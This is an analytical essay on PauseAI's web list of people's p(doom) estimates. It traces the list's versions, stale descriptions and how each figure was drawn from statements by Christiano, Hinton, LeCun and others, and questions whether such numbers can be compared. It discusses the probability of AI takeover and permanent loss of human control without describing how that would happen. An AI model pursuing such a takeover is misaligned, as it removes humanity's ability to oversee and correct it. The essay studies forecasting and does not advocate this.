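# PauseAI's public list of p(doom) estimates

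## What the page contains and how it has changed since 2023

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. People who give a number often don't define the catastrophe. The number is a credence, or degree of belief. According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, someone with a p(doom) of 20% is not claiming that doom has occurred in a fifth of comparable cases. PauseAI, a campaign group, lists well-known people's estimates side by side on a public web page called *List of p(doom) values*.

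The term "p(doom)" predates the current alarm about AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, used it to mean the probability of the world ending from any cause. Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, citing the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by putting a probability of 0.5 near the front of a book.

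For years p(doom) remained shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it to general readers as a score out of 100, on which a high scorer is a "doomer". The term drew attention again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was above 10%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported a rise in questions about p(doom) the next day. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, explained the term to Gizmodo's readers a week later, and in October Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly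 mainstream".

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer and entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 after several years of reading about AI safety, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* gives its goal as a pause in developing the most capable general AI systems until people can prove that they are safe and keep them under democratic control. The group also wants an international AI safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Volunteers now run chapters in over a dozen countries. Meindertsma chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership and approach (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*).

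### The page as a reader meets it

PauseAI opens the page by defining p(doom) as the probability of very bad outcomes from AI, such as human extinction. It says people most often mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity. It also counts a new AI-made biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a social collapse after a large cyberattack, and a nuclear war that AI causes.

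PauseAI's definition of doom is much broader than existential catastrophe, the usual term for human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Suppose a cyberattack brought down the power grid and the banks, and society took thirty years to recover. This could well count as doom under PauseAI's definition, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would still have its long-run prospects.

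PauseAI warns that the people on the list do not all define p(doom) the same way, and that many do not say what period their estimate covers. It says this makes comparison "a bit difficult". That understates the problem, because the same person could consistently give very different probabilities to extinction within ten years and to any very bad outcome at any time.

In an index of its site's pages from early 2026, PauseAI describes the list less carefully, as showing how likely various researchers think it is that AI will cause human extinction. The definition of p(doom) covers far more than extinction, and the list includes people who are not researchers, among them a competition regulator, a blogger and several technology entrepreneurs.

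Each entry has a name, a few words of description and a percentage, and some have a note in brackets. The percentage links to the source, and an instruction above the list tells readers to click it. Entries seldom quote the person, and readers have to follow the link to find out whether the number came from an essay, a podcast or an offhand reply.

The entries for individuals have no dates, so readers can't tell from the list whether an estimate was made in 2022 or last month. The only years in the list are in the notes on two surveys, one of 44 AI safety researchers in 2021 and one of machine learning researchers in 2023. Below the final entry, PauseAI invites readers to join the campaign, however high their own p(doom) is.

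### Who edits the page

PauseAI Global maintains the website, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. The Dutch foundation behind it dates from February 2024, some months after the earliest evidence of the list. Anthony Bailey leads the group's software team, but PauseAI does not name anyone who chooses whose estimates go on the list.

Outsiders can propose changes to the site through GitHub, a service for storing and jointly editing files, where its code and most of its text are public. PauseAI's early instructions, written when the files were under the account "joepio", told contributors to copy the files, edit them and open a pull request, which asks the owners to merge the changes into the original. Merged changes were published automatically. By early 2026, PauseAI had added a simpler route. Contributors log in to a web editor, fill in a form and mark the draft as ready for review,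 and the software opens the pull request. The project's history then contained 2,175 recorded changes across the whole site.

Anyone with a GitHub account can suggest an entry, and somebody at PauseAI decides whether to include it. The instructions cover formatting, images and translation, but neither they nor the list give criteria for inclusion. Readers can't tell whether the editors looked for a representative range of experts, took the numbers that volunteers happened to send in, or picked the ones that would attract notice.

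Netlify, the company that hosts the site, builds a numbered preview of the site for each pull request, and copies of the list survive in several of these previews. The copies help date the list, because PauseAI prints no publication date on it and the day it first appeared is unknown. The earliest known copy, in preview 79, dates from November 2023 or later, because it describes Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as a former short-term chief executive of OpenAI, a post he held for a few days that month. A version without Shear may have been online for months before.

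### From nineteen entries to thirty-one

In that earliest copy, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has nineteen entries, sixteen for people and three for groups, listed from lowest estimate to highest. Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer then at Meta, is first, with a note that doom is less likely than an asteroid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is last. At the bottom of the page, PauseAI offers readers an app to calculate their own estimates.

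The list grew slowly at first. In preview 109, PauseAI added Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, near the high end. In preview 150, it added Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist whose estimate replaced Yudkowsky's as the highest on the list. Meindertsma's entry includes a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Preview 150 also refers to the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, whose results came out in January 2024.

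In preview 158, PauseAI changed only Kokotajlo's description, to "former OpenAI researcher". Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. The preview still describes Jan Leike, who left in May, as OpenAI's alignment lead, so it probably dates from that spring.

Preview 180 was a thorough revision. PauseAI added the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) whom the Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed. It placed them near the low end, between LeCun and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Hinton moved from third-lowest to just above the average of the 44 safety researchers. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, rose much further, from sixth-lowest to above Meindertsma. The instruction to press the percentages was new, and an appeal to join PauseAI had replaced the app.

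The revisions also made the list less precise. In the earliest copy, notes explained what three people's numbers meant. Buterin's number referred specifically to AI takeover, and Hinton's was the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI went unregulated. According to Christiano's note, cumulative risks rise to 50% with the arrival of human-level AI. By preview 150, Buterin's note was gone and Hinton's number had become the chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years. By preview 180, all three notes were gone, and a remark about Hinton's "kinda 50-50" view of good outcomes had replaced his time horizon, the only one the list had given. PauseAI kept its warning that time horizons are often missing.

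The French translation made the list less clear. *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, published by the French group Pause IA, matches preview 180. Its title calls the list a ranking of scientists, though it includes Elon Musk and the head of a US regulator. It defines doom as the annihilation of the human species. In Meindertsma's entry, the translator mistook the remaining 60% of his own probability for the share of people who think "we can pause".

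The May 2026 version is the largest, with twenty-two people and four groups. The new people are Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. The list, which originally began with LeCun and the asteroid, now runs from the highest estimate to the lowest, with Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky at the top and LeCun almost at the bottom.

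The list now includes five physical dangers alongside the people, for a total of thirty-one entries. Ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette is directly below Yudkowsky. A gunshot wound to the chest is between the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, and a single trigger pull is just below Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Weekly BASE jumping for a year is between Silver and the superforecasters. The yearly risk of a shark attack is last, below LeCun.

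### Descriptions that have gone out of date

The editors reordered and expanded the list but left many of the old descriptions unchanged. The May 2026 copy still lists Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, though her time as chair ended in January 2025. It still says LeCun "works at Meta", though he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs. Christiano is still listed as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, but he has since left, and the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

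All three descriptions match preview 180 word for word. They were true in mid-2024, but nobody corrected them when the new people and the everyday dangers were added.

Some of the page's descriptions are also accurate but leave out what a reader would most want to know. Leike is listed as a former alignment lead at OpenAI, with no mention that he now works on alignment at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A reader could easily assume he has left the industry. Kokotajlo's entry omits the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he founded after OpenAI.

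These few words are all the page gives a newcomer for judging whose number to take seriously, so errors in them matter more than they would in a longer profile. A p(doom) from the current head of a federal agency carries different weight from the same figure given by a former official. Because the entries for individuals have no dates, an outdated title, such as a job somebody left in January 2025, is also one of the few signs on the page that an estimate may be old.

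## Listed figures traced to what the person said

PauseAI sorts its entries by size, so the editors need a single number for each person. Many of the original statements don't include one. Some people gave several probabilities for different events, some gave a wide range, and Yann LeCun compared AI doom to an asteroid strike. In these cases, the editors had to choose a number. An entry's place in the list shows roughly what they chose, because some nearby entries have known values. One trigger pull of Russian roulette, for example, has a one-in-six chance of death, or about 16.7%.

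### Paul Christiano's several answers

Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI until 2021. He talked about AI risk on the podcast Bankless in late April 2023, and *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) reported his figures. The same week he published a post, *My views on "doom"*, because people were misreading numbers he had quoted on a podcast. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes two figures from the post. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the post's breakdown of takeover risk.

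| What would happen | Where he said it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover with many or most humans dead | Podcast | 10–20% |
| "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level | Podcast | up to "50-50" |
| AI takeover of any kind | Post | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | Post | 15% |
| Most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI | Post | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI | Post | 46% |

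By powerful AI, Christiano meant AI good enough to make human labor obsolete. His figures overlap, so adding them up would count some futures twice. The 22% for takeover combines the 15% in the table with 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that the first ones build. Of the 20% for most humans dying, 11 points come from takeover and nine from other causes. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, those nine points, and another 15 for humanity wrecking its future in some other way. In more than half of that 46%, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

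Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

In the earliest copy of PauseAI's list, Christiano stands between Lina Khan and Dario Amodei. An earlier version of the table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* gives about 15% for Khan and 10–25% for Amodei, so Christiano's position fits an estimate of 10–20%. The blogger Scott Alexander had already attributed that figure to him before the podcast, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023). PauseAI's editors put the 50% in a bracketed note.

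By preview 180, PauseAI had moved Christiano up beside Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike, a position that fits an estimate of 46% or 50%. Christiano gave the low figure and the high one in the same interview, so the move didn't require him to change his mind. The editors had switched from the chance of a takeover that kills many or most people to the chance of a much broader kind of failure. If they had used his 22% estimate for takeover, he would now be a few lines above Amodei.

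Such numbers can measure very different quantities. In 2019 Christiano estimated that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, according to AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a draft table with a column for what each person was estimating. This is an expected loss, so it could reflect a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

Christiano's newest estimates are lower but describe a much more urgent risk. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 4% covers only twelve months, so it can be lower than an entry near 50% without being a retreat from it. He also wrote there that he expects humanity to lose control permanently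 if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. This claim is conditional, and "expect" suggests a probability above half.

Two months later Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, took this as an estimate of about 10%. But his estimate may not have risen from 4%, because he was choosing between orders of magnitude and 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1% (4% is four times 1%, while 10% is two and a half times 4%). He did add that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

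### Ranges that became a midpoint

Jan Leike took his range of 10–90% from an interviewer in 2023, while he was at OpenAI. The interviewer admitted to not having spent much time on a personal p(doom) and guessed that it was more than 10% and less than 90%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Leike's reply: "That's probably the range I would give too." Neither of them names an event, a period or a condition in this exchange. Leike was ruling out great confidence in either direction but committing himself to little else.

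Leike sounded hopeful that summer. OpenAI had just announced its Superalignment project, a four-year effort, co-led by Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he said of the team's approach, "I think it's pretty likely going to work". That is compatible with a range that starts at 10%, but it fits less well with his position in the May 2026 version of the list, directly below Emad Mostaque, who put his p(doom) at 50% and called it a coin toss. Mostaque was saying that the odds are even, whereas Leike was saying that he didn't know them.

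Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is listed directly above Mostaque. In August 2022 he published an essay on how developers might align transformative AI if it arrived very soon. He called this a nearcast, meaning he assumed an early arrival rather than predicting one. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. He was criticizing other people's overconfidence, and his criticism applied only to a world in which transformative AI comes soon.

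The following March, Alexander listed Karnofsky at 50% "on a somewhat related question". The earlier version of Wikipedia's table also listed Karnofsky at 50%, without the qualification, and gave Leike's full range. Wikipedia's editors have since changed Karnofsky's figure to 10–90%.

The midpoint of 10–90% is 50%, which is probably why both men are listed next to Mostaque. Amodei's entry tests this guess better. His range of 10–25% dates from 2023, and Scribner describes it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Its midpoint is 17.5%, slightly more than the risk from a single trigger pull, and in the May 2026 list Amodei is immediately above that entry. He would be well below it if he were listed by the bottom of his range, and above Yoshua Bengio, who said 20%, if he were listed by the top.

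If that is how the editors ranked him, they were still using the 2023 range eight months after Amodei gave a newer figure. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Since 25% is the top of the old range, he may have grown more worried, but the wording is too vague to tell. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, a war or a permanent dictatorship, and he set no date. Axios published both figures in one week of September 2026. Scribner used the range, while the other article gave the 25% in the same short list as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for human extinction.

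### Geoffrey Hinton's two kinds of estimate

In preview 150, PauseAI reworded the note on Hinton's entry, cutting the period from 30 years to 20 and dropping the condition that AI goes unregulated, but Hinton stayed third from the bottom. The missing condition matters because someone who expects governments to regulate AI effectively could give a high number for an unregulated world and a low one overall.

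The note that replaced it, still in use in May 2026, pairs Hinton's "Kinda 50-50" remark with an earlier figure of 10%. The French group Pause IA explains the remark as about a 50% chance of a good outcome, and the 10% as his earlier figure for catastrophic existential risk. The two numbers measure different things, because the remaining 50% includes merely disappointing futures as well as extinction.

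With this note, the editors moved Hinton next to the average of the 44 safety researchers. Alexander gives about 30% as the average among people working on alignment, and 30% is also halfway between 10% and 50%. If the editors reached 30% by taking that midpoint, they combined a risk of catastrophe with a figure about good outcomes. Hinton's statements cluster around 10–20% and above 50%, and none are near 30%.

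Hinton explained the gap in June 2024, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but came down to 10–20% after allowing for other people's views. Wikipedia labels the first number his "independent impression" and the second "all-things-considered".

An independent impression is what a person concludes from their own reasoning alone. To form an all-things-considered estimate, the person also treats the disagreement of other informed people as evidence. Suppose a scientist's own reasoning points to 60%, but ten equally informed colleagues say 5%. The scientist's all-things-considered estimate should be much lower than 60%, unless they have some reason to trust their own judgment over their colleagues'. An all-things-considered estimate is usually better for making decisions.

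In a list of opinions, estimates that haven't been adjusted towards other people's views have an advantage. If everybody on the list has already adjusted towards everybody else, a reader who sees them agree is partly counting the same opinions twice. PauseAI doesn't say, for any entry, whether the estimate was adjusted. Other writers have quoted only one of Hinton's two numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* gives the "more than 50 percent", and both Axios articles from September 2026 give the 10–20%.

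In 2026 Hinton repeatedly played down the precision of his own figure. He gave 10–20% again on CNN in August, and Scribner quotes him as saying anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". On the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, he said that 10% was a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to work it out. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less.

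That last remark should have changed the number. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is only about 3.5% in the first ten, so 10% within ten years is roughly three times the risk per decade. But Hinton's figure did not change. In October, a Guardian interview again quoted him giving 10–20%, this time over the coming decades, according to the summary in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

By then Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you wouldn't get in. Hinton nearly concedes Huang's point about the number, but he rejects the conclusion that people can ignore it. His use of the number to convey seriousness also explains why it hardly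 changes when his timescale does.

### The two ends of the list

LeCun has been at or near the low end in every version of the list, with the note "less likely than an asteroid". Wikipedia words this more fully as "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" and gives a figure of less than 0.01%. It cites an April 2024 TechRadar article. The earliest copy of PauseAI's list already includes the asteroid comparison and probably predates that article, so the phrase probably came from somewhere else.

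LeCun's comparison with an asteroid impact is a much stronger claim than the 0.01% figure. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago. If impacts that large happen about once every 66 million years, the chance of one in the next century is roughly 1 in 660,000, while 0.01% is 1 in 10,000. LeCun's entry gives no time period, so a reader can't tell whether he meant the next century or all of the future.

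Some of his later statements are more dismissive than others. On X in 2026 he said that any guess was a wild one but that p(doom) was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports. Many people who worry about nuclear war would put its chance this century at several percent, so this wording, unlike the asteroid comparison, is compatible with a p(doom) of 1%. Forlini (2026) reported him at his most dismissive that October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But having zero concerns is an attitude, and a person can have it about a risk they consider small but real.

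In April 2023, LeCun called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight, according to Bove. His objection is to a sudden takeover and doesn't address the route Christiano thought most likely, in which people first deploy AI everywhere and come to depend on it.

At the other end, the figure above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from other people's accounts of his views. Wikipedia cites a July 2023 article in Fast Company for it. Four months earlier, Alexander had written that Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%". AI Impacts lists him at "~1", meaning near certainty, and cites his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. That estimate is for artificial general intelligence "killing literally everyone", which is far narrower than PauseAI's definition of doom.

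Yudkowsky's place in the list fits all three readings. In the May 2026 copy, he is listed just above ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette, which carry about an 84% chance of death (1 − (5/6)¹⁰) if the player spins the cylinder before each pull. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence".

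## Whether the figures can be compared

Sorting estimates by size makes sense only if everyone was estimating the same thing. Isaac King, who wants AI development slowed, argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people who exchange these numbers are often estimating different things. He gave four possible meanings: AI kills everyone within five to ten years; AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years; everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people; and everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. The last two are conditional probabilities, so they leave out the chance that nobody builds such an AI. A person who thinks today's language models are a dead end could consistently give 1% for the first meaning and 80% for the third.

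### What counts as doom, and by when

The choice of event can change one person's figure twentyfold. AI Impacts reproduces the forecaster Peter Wildeford's breakdown of what might happen by 2100. He gave 13% to a rogue AI system taking sole control of the world, 7% to people creating an existential risk by abusing animals or digital minds, 4% to a group of people seizing the world with AI's help, and 1.2% to complete human extinction through AI. His total for existential risk from AI was therefore about 25%, which would put him above Yoshua Bengio on PauseAI's list, while his extinction figure alone would put him below Nate Silver.

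The entry for 44 AI safety researchers covers an unusually broad outcome. It comes from a 2021 survey that Rob Bensinger sent to about 117 people. The two survey questions, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been, either because humanity did too little technical safety research or because AI systems didn't do what people intended. Neither mentions extinction. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates on similar questions.

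Under such a definition, doom can include a future in which nobody dies. *Taboo p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, contrasts a person who expects AI to take humans apart for their atoms with one who expects humans to lose power slowly, though everyone may live very well. Both could report a p(doom) of 40%, but they would probably favor different responses.

Deadlines seem to matter less than King's examples suggest, at least when the deadline is distant. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was, varying the wording between respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% with a deadline of 100 years. The median was 5% in both cases. Either most respondents expected any such disaster within a century, or they paid little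 attention to the deadline.

Changing a short deadline can change the risk considerably. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) restated Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade as a risk by 2030, which shortened the period from ten years to about four. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years corresponds to about 4% over four.

### Bengio's 20% and Meindertsma's 40%

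Bengio's entry shows what a missing condition can hide. In 2023 he said he had arrived at "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Wikipedia's editors quote an account of his reasoning, which began with a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. If all his risk runs through that event, then

20% = 50% × 40%,

so he thought human-level AI, if it came within the decade, had a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. But he may also have been counting AI that arrives later. If he thought human-level AI was almost certain to come eventually, the figure given such AI falls back towards 20%.

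He also estimated a more than 50% chance that AI or its users would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If this estimate is also conditional on human-level AI within the decade, multiplying it by the first 50% gives more than 25%, which is higher than his answer. He must then have expected at least a fifth of such attacks to fall short of catastrophe.

A colleague could agree with Bengio that human-level AI would carry a 40% risk, but think it 90% likely that such AI will arrive within the decade. Her p(doom) would be 36%. PauseAI's editors would list her well above Bengio, as the more pessimistic about AI, even though they disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

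Joep Meindertsma's p(doom) of 40% depends on what people do, because the note on his entry assigns the remaining 60% largely to "we can pause". Suppose that "largely" means at least half of the 60 points, and that a pause would prevent doom. Then the chance of no pause is at most 70%, and all 40 points of doom fall within it, so his risk without a pause is at least 57%. That risk approaches 100% if almost all the good outcomes involve a pause. This conditional figure is the important one for a campaigner, because his case for campaigning is that a pause would cut the risk from that figure to zero.

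In 2019, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave estimated the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm in three scenarios. AI Impacts records his estimates as 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. PauseAI's format has room for only one of these estimates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes the term "p(doom)", partly for this reason. In an X thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he wrote that "you want action-conditional doom". He added that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI will go, and that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully. He thought it works socially like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

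Yudkowsky's replacement also has difficulties. One reader asked whether he meant a national regulator's policy or a treaty's, and another pointed out that any policy leaves some probability of extinction. A third defended asking for the probability of an AI takeover, and would deal with a missing condition by asking for more probabilities. This reader argued that someone who works on preventing a takeover should have a model of the danger that yields a rough number, and should know how that number changes if, say, a responsible company has a three-year lead.

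The supplement to Yudkowsky's book, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, also warns that readers may misunderstand a high estimate. A person may give one because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If most people mean the second and readers assume the first, the estimates could discourage efforts to prevent catastrophe.

### Group averages and missing people

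PauseAI ranks group averages alongside individuals' estimates, though an average may not match anyone's opinion. The entry for machine learning researchers uses the mean from the 2023 survey and gives the medians of 5–10% in a note. On the question with the 100-year deadline, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. Nine researchers answering 5% and one answering 99% would produce exactly those figures. If PauseAI ranked the group by its median, it would fall below Vitalik Buterin, to around Silver's position or lower.

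AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, defends the survey against the criticism that its result depends on one question. Every respondent who finished was asked in two ways about outcomes like extinction, and across four precise wordings the median was 5% three times and 10% once. This is good evidence that the median reflects what these researchers would say, but they may not be able to foresee such outcomes. Shendruk quotes a warning from the survey's paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that subject experts often forecast poorly.

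Another group entry, "AI engineer", comes with a note that the survey's methodology "may be flawed". PauseAI still ranks it, just above Meindertsma.

The superforecasters' entry comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants, who included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks, spent months giving estimates and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert said 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. PauseAI also notes that the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which humanity might survive, at 12%. Few participants changed their minds, although the tournament paid people for persuading others.

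This entry is one of the few with a stated event, a deadline and a known group of respondents, and it is almost at the bottom of the list. The AI experts answered the same question and gave an estimate about eight times higher, so the low figure doesn't prove that careful questions produce low answers.

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a 2026 Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median in the 40–60% band. The AI researchers' median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are not a random sample.

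PauseAI doesn't say how it chose the individuals on its list. The May 2026 version omits Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Grady Booch, a software engineer, both of whom Wikipedia lists at or near 0%. Booch compared his p(doom) to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. Without these two, Yann LeCun is the only individual on the list with an estimate lower than the superforecasters'. The omissions aren't all low estimates, since PauseAI also leaves out Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark, whom Wikipedia lists at 90% or more.

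A list of numbers also excludes anyone who won't give one, including well-informed people who think the question is meaningless. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer a figure because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

### Russian roulette among the forecasts

The 84% risk from ten trigger pulls is correct only if the cylinder is spun before each pull. Without the spins, a six-chamber revolver with one bullet would be certain to fire by the sixth pull, and the entry would belong above those for Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. PauseAI lists it below both, which is consistent with spinning before each pull.

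Comparisons with physical dangers do help readers grasp how large a probability is. Lina Khan described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, but PauseAI lists her directly below one round of Russian roulette, a 1/6 risk that few people would feel optimistic about. Axios made a similar comparison in September 2026, imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

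Listing the forecasts among physical risks makes them look as well established as those risks. Repeated trials would confirm the 1/6 risk in Russian roulette, which anyone can work out by counting chambers, but nobody can rerun the century to check Khan's forecast. The physical risks don't share a time horizon either. Russian roulette covers a single trigger pull, the shark entry covers one year, and the gunshot entry assumes the person has already been shot. LeCun's entry, just above the shark entry, has no period, so readers can learn very little from their order.

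Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* handles this better by converting forecasts to a risk per year before comparing them with everyday hazards. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 becomes roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, if the risk is the same every year. Globaia leaves the AI researchers' 10% unconverted because their survey set no date. PauseAI's editors could likewise leave most of their entries unconverted, but they would then have few figures to compare.

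Even a perfect conversion would not account for how many people would die. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, while lowering the risk of one game of Russian roulette by the same amount would save a thousandth of a life.

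### Whether the numbers rest on anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to the estimates on PauseAI's list even if they all had the same event, deadline and conditions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

An insurer can estimate your risk of a car crash from the record of similar drivers, but there is no such record for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Forecasters also lack a model comparable to the physical model that astronomers use, along with data on thousands of smaller impacts, to estimate the risk from asteroids too large for anyone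 to have seen strike. That leaves the forecaster's track record as a way to judge an estimate, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction.

They also give a mathematical reason why track records can't settle the matter. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under a common scoring rule. So a person could exaggerate one-in-a-million risks all their life without anybody noticing.

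This argument is strong for the lowest estimates on PauseAI's list but weaker for the rest. If someone habitually gave 20% to events that happen 1% of the time, the error would be clear after about fifty events, because they would have expected ten to happen and seen one or none. Bengio's 20% can't be checked this way because there are no similar events to score him on.

Shendruk and Jake Gold restated the case after Hubinger's post. Shendruk called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and also rejected averaging, because it turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, was more concerned with how the public interprets the figures. Gold argues that people who hear 10% from a head of alignment science assume it rests on the kind of evidence an epidemiologist has, such as past outbreaks and known biology.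 Gold thinks insiders should warn people and explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

The best reply I know of came earlier, in Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* on Astral Codex Ten. It argues that removing the number only makes the guess vaguer, since "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and people would act differently on each. A probability doesn't imply much knowledge, because a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both deserve 50%. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a figure can ask. Judgment without a formal model can also work. When good forecasters give one-off political events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen.

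Alexander says that citing Bengio's 20% is like citing climatologists' belief in global warming, because it points people to an expert's reasons, which they can read. I think the comparison is right for a single entry but less helpful for the list. Climatologists largely agree, so a layperson can rely on their belief, but Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, have entries that point to opposite conclusions.

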